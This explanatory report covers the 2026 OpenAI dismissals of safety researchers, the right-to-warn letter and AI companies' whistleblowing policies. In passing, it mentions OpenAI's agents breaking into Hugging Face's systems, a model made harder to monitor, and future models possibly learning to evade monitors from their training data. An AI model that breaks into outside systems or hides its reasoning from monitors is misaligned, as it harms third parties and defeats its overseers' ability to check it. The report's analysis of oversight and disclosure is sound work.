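The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust its work depended on. According to the *Journal*, they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. They wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time". They denied being the source of The Information's article or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get someone dismissed, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

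Each also posted a separate account, and the accounts differ. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety had called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

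Wang said OpenAI gave a different reason for dismissing her, that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. She said she later opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive "within minutes".

Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to the letter, he had coordinated his work on monitoring with board members and executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

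OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had "parted ways" with the three after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. An internal memo attributed to a research leader praised their work and denied that the decisions were about "raising safety concerns or speaking out". A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct".

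Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three fired researchers had broken. By then, no outside review was known to have tested either side's account.

### Which parts are still disputed

OpenAI has been inconsistent about METR. It did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini, but its spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. This implies that such sharing was at least part of the complaint, which fits the *Journal*'s first report and Korbak's account of the meeting.

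Both sides could be right about some of the facts. Balesni may have had senior support for working with outsiders but no permission to share a particular document. Korbak's job may have required him to talk to METR every day, and he may still have told its staff something that OpenAI had decided to withhold. The letter adds that internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, which had no precedent, while OpenAI calls its policies clear. OpenAI could settle much of this disagreement by publishing the relevant rule and the date staff received it, and such a rule probably contains few secrets.

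Wang's case depends on how many messages she opened, when she opened them, and whether she had asked for her access to be removed, all of which system logs should show. Dismissal seems harsh for a mistake she reported immediately, if her account is complete, but many employers would dismiss her if she read more than one message, whatever her views on safety. OpenAI has not publicly given its version.

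The timing makes retaliation plausible. All three had posted on X in September, calling for AI companies to slow down or drawing attention to safety concerns, and two had worked on an investigation that embarrassed OpenAI. But public support for slowing down cannot alone explain the dismissals. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for "pacing" AI development, a term Wang had coined, and the vast majority of them evidently kept their jobs. The dismissals more likely had something to do with how the three handled information, though OpenAI may have punished them more severely because of who they were and what they had said.

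The researchers can't easily prove that they did nothing wrong. Publishing the documents they shared would show whether anything in them was sensitive, but it might breach their confidentiality agreements. OpenAI can discuss its own documents more freely, though it has legal reasons not to discuss former employees in detail. The public has therefore heard almost nothing about what anyone disclosed, despite much discussion of trust and norms.

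*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by supporters of AI whistleblowers, presents the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. That argument doesn't depend on the researchers being innocent, because even if OpenAI had excellent reasons to dismiss them, outsiders couldn't tell, and neither could colleagues deciding whether to answer further questions from METR.

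### What David Robinson could say

Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and said he had led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches. TechCrunch reported on his resignation essay on 3 October and did not connect his departure with the dismissals. The table sorts the main statements quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

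| Robinson's statement | Type | Could it breach a confidentiality agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "culture is broken" | Opinion | No |
| AI companies should plan as carefully as nuclear plants or busy airports | Opinion | No |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Public fact | No, because OpenAI had announced it |
| OpenAI relies on trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures" | Opinion about a public policy | No |
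| Robinson never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe | Inside knowledge about staffing | Possibly |
| Staff were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom considered big changes | Inside knowledge about working practices | Possibly |

The last two statements are the most informative, because an outsider could not have made them. They might also count as confidential under a broad contract. The release that OpenAI used until 2024 defined proprietary information to include the company's staffing and practices. Robinson's contract isn't public, and OpenAI may well have seen no breach in such general remarks. But staff who agree to wording that broad depend on the company to ignore harmless disclosures, and a company could do that only for speakers it likes.

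None of the quoted passages includes a failed test, an internal document or an account of a particular launch decision. Robinson led the writing of the safety reports and presumably knew some facts that were not in them. Robinson could write that the scale of OpenAI's failures was growing, but readers could check this only against incidents that OpenAI or its victims had made public.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Readers can't easily check that statement either, but OpenAI can choose to publish evidence for its claims, while a former employee needs the company's permission to do the same.

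The essay is good evidence that someone can leave OpenAI and criticise it harshly in public, which the exit papers of 2024 would have forbidden. It is weaker evidence about current staff, because OpenAI can still dismiss them. Jacob Coxon's resignation posts about OpenAI and Anthropic, a month earlier, were also mostly opinion, as was an essay in *The New York Times* by an OpenAI researcher who quit early in 2026. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that she saw "a potential for manipulating users" in the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

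Resigning also frees researchers from company review of what they publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, gave publishing constraints as one of his reasons for leaving in October 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. After leaving, a researcher like him can choose his own subjects and conclusions but still cannot use the company's unpublished data.

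### Three other disputes about retaliation

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to a report by The Information that The Decoder summarised. Aschenbrenner was on the company's long-term safety team and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had joined a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman the previous November.

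In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He believed he was really fired over a memo he had shared with board members, in which he criticised OpenAI's security against spies. He had also refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign after it removed Altman.

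*OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*, a blog post, said that OpenAI had not replied more than a week after the interview and warned readers that they had heard only one side. In July, an OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that his security concerns had not led to his departure and that the company disagreed with many of his claims.

Aschenbrenner's description of the document closely resembles Balesni's account of removing sensitive details two years later. If both men are right, OpenAI has twice dismissed safety researchers for a kind of sharing that they thought was normal. It could also be that safety researchers tend to judge for themselves what is sensitive, and that OpenAI has repeatedly disagreed with their judgement. Aschenbrenner's case gave staff reason to know by 2024 that removing the obvious secrets from a document might not protect them.

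The second dispute, which did not concern confidential information, began in January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to KFGO's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, and she called that "absolutely false". An outsider can establish only that she objected and that OpenAI later dismissed her. Evidence about the alleged discrimination would be in a personnel file, which the company has good reason to keep private for the colleague's sake and its own.

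A former xAI engineer sued the company in June 2026. Filing a complaint doesn't prove its allegations, but if a lawsuit survives the early stages, the company usually has to hand over relevant emails, and its managers may have to answer questions under oath. That could reveal whether xAI treated other staff differently for the same conduct. Many lawsuits end in a confidential settlement, though, and the public may then learn no more than it knows about the OpenAI dismissals.

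These cases come from a biased sample, so they may not show a pattern. Newspapers are more likely to report the dismissal of a prominent critic than that of an unknown salesperson who forwarded a customer list. Safety researchers also deal with outside experts more often than most colleagues do, so a company that enforced its rules impartially would still catch more of them. The most useful comparison would be with product or sales staff who shared equally sensitive material, but no company has published one.

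Looking only at dismissals could also understate retaliation, because a company can dissolve a team without anyone having to prove or deny a breach of confidentiality. Platformer described in 2024 how executives often lose interest in teams that study a product's harms and gradually stop funding them. After employees complain in public, the company dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

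### The case for strict confidentiality

The most familiar reason for strict confidentiality rules is to keep trade secrets from rivals. Companies would have less reason to do expensive research, including safety research, if any employee could give it away.

Security is a better reason for confidentiality from the public's point of view. Staff who investigated the Hugging Face break-in would have known how the agents got out, which credentials they used and perhaps which other systems they had reached. Publishing those details before the victims had fixed the weakness could have helped criminals repeat the attack. Blumenthal's office noted that the break-ins could count as a federal crime, which gave OpenAI a legal reason to control who discussed the evidence, but also a motive to tell investigators as little as possible.

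Some technical details, such as how a model helped with a weapon or how testers got past a safeguard, are dangerous to publish, no matter who owns them. Future models might also learn to avoid a monitoring system if a description of what it misses ended up in their training data.

Another reason for confidentiality is trust between colleagues. OpenAI said that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". This describes a practical problem, though it can also sound like a demand for loyalty. If managers expect the safety team to leak, they will stop inviting its members to meetings and writing down awkward facts where the team can see them. The safety team would then know less, and its later warnings would be worse.

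Researchers can also lose trust in their employer. The three researchers argued that people at OpenAI who fear sudden dismissal may keep their doubts out of writing and avoid sharing early results with anyone who might object. This argument would hold even if OpenAI's complaints about the three were correct.

The argument about trade secrets is hardest to apply when the same fact is both a secret and a safety problem. One example is the technique that reportedly made Astra harder to monitor. A competitor could benefit from knowing how it works, but everyone the model might harm has a stake in whether its reasoning can still be read. An employee could often disclose the effect and leave out the method. Rivals would find little to copy in the statement "Our newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor than the last one's", though they might infer that the company had changed something important.

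### How the recipient changes the argument

Most of these harms depend on who receives the information. The table compares publishing the information with disclosing it to an independent evaluator that has promised to keep it private.

| Information | Main harm if published | Main harm if an evaluator receives it in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| How the company trained a model | Rivals copy it | Rivals may get it if the evaluator has weak security |
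| A way past a safeguard | Attackers use it | Small, and the evaluator may need it for testing |
| A summary of a failed safety test | Damage to the company's reputation | Small |
| An email in which an executive overrules the safety team | Damage to reputation, and less candour between colleagues | Less candour between colleagues |

Strict confidentiality towards the public is therefore much easier to defend than strict confidentiality towards METR. A company can still object that an evaluator's staff might leak and that the evaluator may also work for competitors. If employees pass on documents informally, managers also lose the chance to correct a misunderstanding before the evaluator relies on it. These concerns support agreeing on a secure way to share material, but they do little to justify leaving staff unsure whether they may answer an evaluator's question.

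The right-to-warn letter of June 2024 went further and asked companies to tolerate some public disclosure of confidential information about risks once other channels had failed. A company could reject that request and still give its staff wide freedom to talk to evaluators.

### Why vague rules matter most to staff who deal with evaluators

Suppose Hanna becomes her company's contact for an outside evaluator. She has $180,000 of unvested shares, which she would lose if the company dismissed her. The rules on sharing are vague, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that the company will later treat any particular exchange as grounds for dismissal. A colleague who answers one question faces an average loss of $1,800. If Hanna has 50 exchanges and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one gets her dismissed is:

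> 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 40%

Her average loss is about $71,000, plus her salary while she looks for another job. If clearer rules cut the risk to 0.1% per exchange, the total risk falls to about 5% and the average loss to about $9,000. The real risks are surely not independent, since a company that accepts the first ten exchanges will probably accept the eleventh. This assumes the company's standards stay the same, and the researchers complained that OpenAI's had changed.

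Hanna can protect herself by sending the evaluator less. She might wait for written approval of every document, answer only the exact question she is asked, or leave out a result nobody has asked about. Her managers would see each choice as responsible. The evaluator may never find out that it missed something, so its report could make the model look safer than it is.

A vague rule has some advantages for an employer. Nobody can list every secret in advance, and an employee who wants to leak could exploit gaps in a precise rule. Staff also have to use judgement when something as unusual as the Hugging Face break-in happens. But a company can keep a broad rule and still reduce the risk to people who act in good faith. For example, it could give them a named person who must answer requests within a day, or warn them before dismissing them for a first mistake. Neither measure would protect someone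 who sold a trade secret.

It is harder to establish whether the October dismissals have reduced contact with evaluators. The dismissed researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and they may well have heard this directly. They also had an interest in showing that OpenAI had done wider damage by dismissing them. Current employees would be best placed to confirm the claim, but they would have to risk their jobs to do so publicly.

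### OpenAI's outside assessors since November

The researchers wrote in their letter that they feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". OpenAI did not end the work, and on 16 November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company.

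On 12 September, before the dismissals, Altman pledged to give outside evaluators the same level of access as employees. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports that the pilot appeared much more restrictive and that many safety researchers thought it fell far short of the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but agreed that the programme did not meet the pledge. No public evidence links the narrower terms to the dismissals, and OpenAI's lawyers might have insisted on those terms anyway.

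The programme has written protocols covering assessors' discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Someone in Korbak's old job could point to them if the company later objected to a conversation. But the protocols could also make it easier to dismiss people for conversations they don't cover. An employee who knows about a problem that no assessor has asked about would then need permission to mention it, possibly from the manager responsible for the problem.

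## The right-to-warn letter and company policies on raising concerns

On 4 June 2024, some OpenAI staff made four requests in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One was for a way to take problems to an independent body without a manager's permission. OpenAI had released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it only twelve days earlier, and it did not admit outside assessors until more than two years after the letter.

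### The signatories and their argument

Thirteen people signed the letter, and six of them withheld their names.

| Company | Current staff | Former staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4, all anonymous | 7, of whom 2 anonymous |
| Google DeepMind | 1, named | 1, named |

No current OpenAI employee signed by name, which fits the signatories' statement that some of them feared retaliation. The only named signatory who still worked at either company was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had signed a confidential non-disparagement agreement when he left Anthropic. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Thirteen signatories is a tiny number compared with the two companies' staff, so the letter doesn't show how many colleagues agreed.

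The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments, and none to tell civil society. They did not expect companies with so much money at stake to volunteer the information, and they doubted that specially designed corporate governance would change this. They said that current and former staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account until governments could oversee them effectively, but that confidentiality agreements let staff complain only to the company at fault. Lawrence Lessig, who represented the group pro bono, called employees "an important line of safety defense", according to TIME.

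This argument is strongest where governments require little disclosure. If the law requires companies to report their safety test results, the public depends less on staff for that information, though staff may still be the only people who can tell whether a report is complete.

### No penalties for criticism

Under the letter's first principle, companies would commit not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by hindering "any vested economic benefit". To comply, a company would have to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard contracts, send a waiver to everyone who had already signed one, and stop using its control over share sales against critics.

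This would cost the company little beyond lawyers' time, but it could no longer buy silence from people it dismisses after a dispute about safety. The strongest objection is that "risk-related" has no clear boundary. A manager who lost his job for bullying could present the dispute as a fight over safety, and the company might be unable to answer without revealing what his colleagues had said about him.

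Under this principle, the company could still sue over false and damaging statements and keep clauses that cover only unrelated subjects. Some petty complaints would become public, but a large company can survive those. The principle would also give employees only partial protection. Hanna, the invented researcher, would keep her $300,000 of vested shares, but the principle would not protect her $180,000 of unvested shares if the company dismissed her.

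### An anonymous channel that reaches outsiders

The second principle is that companies should provide a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former staff can raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. With an ordinary hotline, staff have to trust the employer not to try to identify them. To make anonymity verifiable, a company would need an outside operator and enough public detail about the system for an engineer to check it.

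A hotline costs little to run, but giving an independent organisation sensitive information creates a security risk. In a paper on outside reviews of AI companies, Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One. Homewood and colleagues recommend precautions that other industries already use, such as logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

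The content of a report can identify its author, which is a harder problem. If only six people saw Hanna's test result, the company can narrow the source of any report that describes it to those six, however good the software is. An independent organisation could reduce this risk by asking about the result during a routine review, so that the company never learns that anyone reported it. This works only if the organisation already reviews the company regularly.

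Staff who aren't sure whether they have found a problem can get more limited help. AIWI, the group that supports AI whistleblowers, runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. Experts who can't see the evidence can give only general answers, but these may be enough for someone to decide whether a worry is worth pursuing.

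### Freedom to criticise in public

The third principle asks companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and let staff raise concerns about risks with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. To follow this, a company would have to tell staff in writing that they may discuss risks without approval, and stop managers from punishing those who do. Journalists and competitors would embarrass the company by quoting its own employees against it. A company about to list its shares would also need legal advice on what staff could say.

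The main objection is that people will stop disagreeing candidly at work if a colleague might repeat the argument in public. The company could protect private conversations while still allowing staff to give their own opinions publicly. Anthropic already seems to tolerate some public comment by staff, since two current employees publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's resignation posts without any known penalty.

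The letter leaves unclear what staff may do with information that is confidential but not a trade secret, such as an email in which an executive overrules the safety team. The third principle protects only intellectual property, so it seems to let an employee describe the email publicly at once. The fourth, on confidential information, implies that the employee should try other channels first.

In a statement about its policy, OpenAI (2026) allows raising concerns but forbids current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. This is close to what the signatories wanted. But the policy itself, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), lists any unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct that colleagues should report.

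### Confidential information as a last resort

The fourth and most demanding principle is that companies should not retaliate against current or former staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that staff should not release such information unnecessarily and should start with an anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wrote, staff "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

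To adopt the letter's principle on public disclosure, a company would have to write an exception into its confidentiality agreements and promise not to dismiss, sue or financially punish anyone who used it properly. It would also have to define when its internal process has failed, which the letter does not do. For example, if an employee reported internally that a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, that definition would determine when they could go public.

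| What happens next | Has the process failed? |
|---|---|
| Nobody replies for three months | Yes |
| The board agrees with her but releases the model anyway | Probably, because the danger remains |
| Independent experts study the evidence and conclude that she is wrong | No, even if she still disagrees |
| The company plans to release the model tomorrow, before anyone can review her report | Unclear |

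A company could settle the last case by promising to complete a review within a day when a release is close, or to delay the release until someone has answered her. Either promise would slow the company somewhat. It would also always face the risk that a sincere but mistaken employee would reveal its secrets.

The best argument against the principle is that it lets the person who lost an internal argument decide whether to publish. Many people may hold the same secret, and it takes only one of them to release it. In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 200 people at Hanna's company know about a dangerous technique, and each has a 0.5% chance of wrongly deciding that the public must hear about it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is:

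> 1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

Almost everyone in this example has good judgement, but the secret probably still gets out. The company can't make it secret again, and if it helps people build weapons, strangers may be harmed.

The requirement to use other channels first answers much of this objection. If an independent expert hears each concern and persuades nine out of ten mistaken people that they are wrong, each person's chance of publishing wrongly falls to 0.05%, and the total risk falls to about 10%. The company could reduce the harm further by banning the publication of some information, such as instructions for making a weapon or getting past a safeguard. Hanna would seldom need to publish those, because she could say that the model failed a biological weapons test, that the board knew, and that the company released it anyway.

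The same arithmetic is also an argument for disclosure. If a danger is real and the company is hiding it, the public needs only one of the 200 to speak. A rule that silences all of them prevents justified disclosures as well as mistaken ones, and the company, which decides whether to enforce the rule, has a financial interest in preventing both.

Some employers already operate under a similar rule. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, EU law may protect someone who goes to the media after internal or official channels have failed to act in time. It may also protect someone who reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, or that involving the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The policy gives OpenAI's employees elsewhere no similar assurance. The European rule is narrower than the letter's proposal because it covers breaches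 of EU law rather than risks in general, but the appendix shows that a company can put the conditions for going public in writing.

A little evidence suggests that people try internal channels first. AIWI looked at six named AI whistleblowers and found that all had raised concerns internally before going outside, and that each case led to some change at the company. One was Timnit Gebru, who left Google after a dispute over research on AI ethics. Six well-known cases can't show how often internal reports fail, because people whose managers fixed the problem had no reason to become whistleblowers. They also can't show how many other employees would skip the internal stage if companies promised not to punish them.

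The principle is therefore much easier to defend at a company whose staff can reach an independent expert. Without one, Hanna has to judge alone whether the company has failed, and no neutral party can tell the company that she was right.

### How the companies responded in 2024

OpenAI welcomed the discussion but did not accept the demands. A spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". OpenAI had already launched an anonymous reporting line, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. This met part of what the signatories wanted, but it did not give staff a channel to an independent organisation.

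Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME's request for comment. TIME's article contains no reaction from Anthropic, only a March 2023 statement about AI risk that the letter links to. A month after the letter, Anthropic promised not to use its non-disparagement agreements against former staff who raised safety concerns. This promise met much of the letter's first principle, but Anthropic did not present it as a response to the letter.

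Jacob Hilton, who signed the letter, thought OpenAI deserved credit for dropping its ban on criticism. But he warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" if they disclosed something, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. No leading AI company is known to have since adopted all four of the letter's principles.

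### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its internal rules on raising concerns, the three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024). It was still the only one on 30 July 2025, when a campaign began asking the others to publish theirs. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) lists more than 30 supporters, including Russell, Lessig and the anti-corruption group Transparency International.

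The campaign wants companies to publish their full policies and, eventually, data on how well those policies work, such as the number of reports and what happened to the people who made them. AIWI's *AI Companies* argues that publishing a whistleblowing policy gives nothing to competitors, because the policy describes procedures and contains no trade secrets. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

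Publishing a policy makes it easier to hold a company to its promises. A published policy proves little about whether managers follow it, and reviewing internal rules for release takes time, though it should take days rather than months. At least one company was hostile to the campaign. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an AI company, which it does not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

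Anthropic and OpenAI have since gone further. Anthropic published its rules on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. AIWI points out that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because separate, unpublished rules cover other misconduct. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page whistleblowing policy with a thirteen-page one. Drew wrote in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that the change could push other companies to follow.

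AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the old policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new policy significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving the critique, so the campaign may not have caused it.

### What the companies promise now

The table draws on the companies' published policies and codes of conduct, and on their answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Google's and xAI's answers come from the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Google reported no changes in 2026, and xAI did not answer that year.

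| Company | Is the policy public? | Who receives reports | Anonymous reports | Retaliation forbidden | Former staff covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Managers, compliance, HR, legal and security | Yes | Yes | Explicitly only in the EU |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer, for those breaches | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Only Google's code of conduct | Board, ethics officer, legal, HR and an outside party | Yes | Yes | Yes, with fewer channels |
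| Meta | Only a summary in its code of conduct | For AI risks, a planned process ending with the Chief AI Officer and the head of alignment | Planned for AI risks | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Code of conduct, not specific to AI | Managers, HR, legal and compliance | Yes | Yes | Not confirmed |
| xAI | No | Managers, HR and legal | Yes, with no stated technical safeguards | In general terms | Not confirmed |

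Every company promises not to retaliate, and all have or plan some form of anonymous reporting. They differ more in whether outsiders can read the rules and whether a report can reach someone independent of management. Meta's planned process would send every report about AI risk to executives responsible for building or overseeing the technology, so a researcher who thinks those executives are the problem would have little reason to use it.

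The next table covers the letter's requests about criticism and confidential information. It leaves out the request for a culture of open criticism, because no policy document can establish one.

| Company | No ban on criticism over risks | Protection for revealing confidential information publicly as a last resort |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, except in mutual agreements | Its policy mentions this only for the EU |
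| Anthropic | Yes, according to its survey answer | Yes, according to its survey answer |
| Google DeepMind | Not for London staff on older contracts | Yes, according to its survey answer |
| Meta | No, it is enforcing a ban against a former executive | No known promise |
| Microsoft | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| xAI | Not confirmed | It reports protection only for going to regulators |

Anthropic and Google both chose the survey option for full, explicit protection of staff who go to outsiders ("e.g., regulators, accredited journalists, civil-society groups") when internal channels fail. If their internal rules provide this, the two companies have accepted most of the letter's hardest demand. OpenAI chose the same option but added a note that referred only to government agencies, so companies may have had regulators in mind when they answered. A DeepMind researcher would be unwise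 to rely on the survey answer alone when deciding whether to talk to a journalist.

### How OpenAI handles a safety concern

OpenAI's policy separates misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, from AI safety concerns, which include weak safeguards and breaches of the company's safety framework. For a safety concern, an employee needs only a reasonable belief that it "needs to be further addressed". This low bar suits staff who can't prove that a model will cause harm.

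The process after that is weaker. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to say when the review has finished. The compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may send the matter to senior leaders or a committee of the board. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

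Suppose an OpenAI employee reported that executives had released a model despite a failed test. If compliance found that the executives had seen the result and discussed it properly, it could close the matter, even if their decision was reckless. AIWI found no appeal process in the policy and no way for the employee to take the case directly to the board committee. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this, since a compliance officer is seldom qualified to overrule technical experts on whether a model is safe. But the letter's signatories wanted an independent organisation with relevant expertise to hear such disagreements.

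Under the policy, staff are "always free" to report to an outside authority, such as a government agency or Congress, without warning OpenAI first. The policy's examples do not include independent evaluators such as METR, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 suggests that this omission can matter.

### How far to trust the ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) has the most detailed comparison of companies' whistleblowing policies. It scores them from 0 to 10 on 29 points, using public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gives no marks where it has no information.

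| Company | Overall policy score | Exceptions to NDAs and non-disparagement terms | Protection for public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 9 | 0 |
| Google | 5.6 | 9 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between xAI and the others is large enough to be meaningful, although xAI's score is low partly because it has disclosed so little. The order of the top three is probably not meaningful, because several scores don't match the evidence. OpenAI gets zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes it. Google gets zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, although it told the Future of Life Institute that it does so. If the overall score is the average of the five category scores, as it appears to be, correcting OpenAI's mark would raise its overall score to about 5.6. Accepting Google's answers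 on deadlines would raise Google's to about 6.3, ahead of both rivals.

Other assessments also conflict. The index gives OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI could not find one in OpenAI's policy. AIWI also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three. That evaluation covered Google as a whole rather than DeepMind and may have used different criteria, but its result is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's score, which is close to the best in the AI industry.

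None of the nine companies in the index got any marks for measuring how well its whistleblowing system works or for having an outside body certify it. The Future of Life Institute cites Microsoft, which the index does not rate, as an example of a company that publishes annual whistleblowing statistics.

### What insiders think of the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors and concluded that "a large share" of insiders did not know of or understand their company's whistleblowing system, though it gave no percentage. One person in its anonymous survey found it uncomfortable to ask about the procedures. Another expected that using them would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that a manager would automatically learn if someone took the whistleblowing training.

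These accounts probably overstate the problem, because people who distrust their employer are more likely to talk to a whistleblower support group. They are still useful examples of how a system can fail. If managers see who takes the training, staff may avoid it, and the company may then conclude that nobody has concerns.

The companies could produce much better evidence. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymous survey showing that at least 70% of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company-wide average could still hide a problem, since most employees never learn anything alarming. If 95% of 2,000 office and sales staff felt safe but only 40% of 100 safety researchers did, the company would report about 92%. To show the gap, it would have to publish the safety team's answers separately, if the team was large enough to keep answers anonymous.

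### What a written policy cannot show

Google received a high mark for exceptions to its NDAs and non-disparagement terms four months before the public learned that some DeepMind staff in London had contracts forbidding criticism of the company. The mark may have been correct, because a company can exempt reports to regulators and still ban criticism in the press. But readers could not tell from the score that the ban existed.

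The index gives Meta full marks for protecting former staff and for training employees, but Meta is still pursuing Sarah Wynn-Williams over her memoir. The index describes Meta's reasonable policy scores as "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement".

A ban on retaliation also leaves the company to decide what counts as retaliation. OpenAI's definition includes isolating someone or cutting their responsibilities, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". If Hanna got a poor review three months after reporting a concern, it could be described as either retaliation or performance management. The same policy treats mishandling restricted data as misconduct, so the company might consider it grounds for dismissal if she sent a document to support her concern. She might also be unable to enforce the ban. AIWI warns that internal policies don't usually create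 legal rights for at-will employees.

AIWI cites research in which people who had reported internally made up more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than reporting externally, because the figure may only reflect how many people use internal channels. If 95% of whistleblowers start internally, they would make up about 95% of retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many people used each route without suffering retaliation.

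A reporting policy also depends on how clear the rules it helps to enforce are. Anthropic's published channel covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so staff can use it only if they can tell when a breach has happened. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored policies of this kind at twelve companies against practices from industries like aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. An employee can hardly report a company for deciding against a pause if it promised only to consider one.

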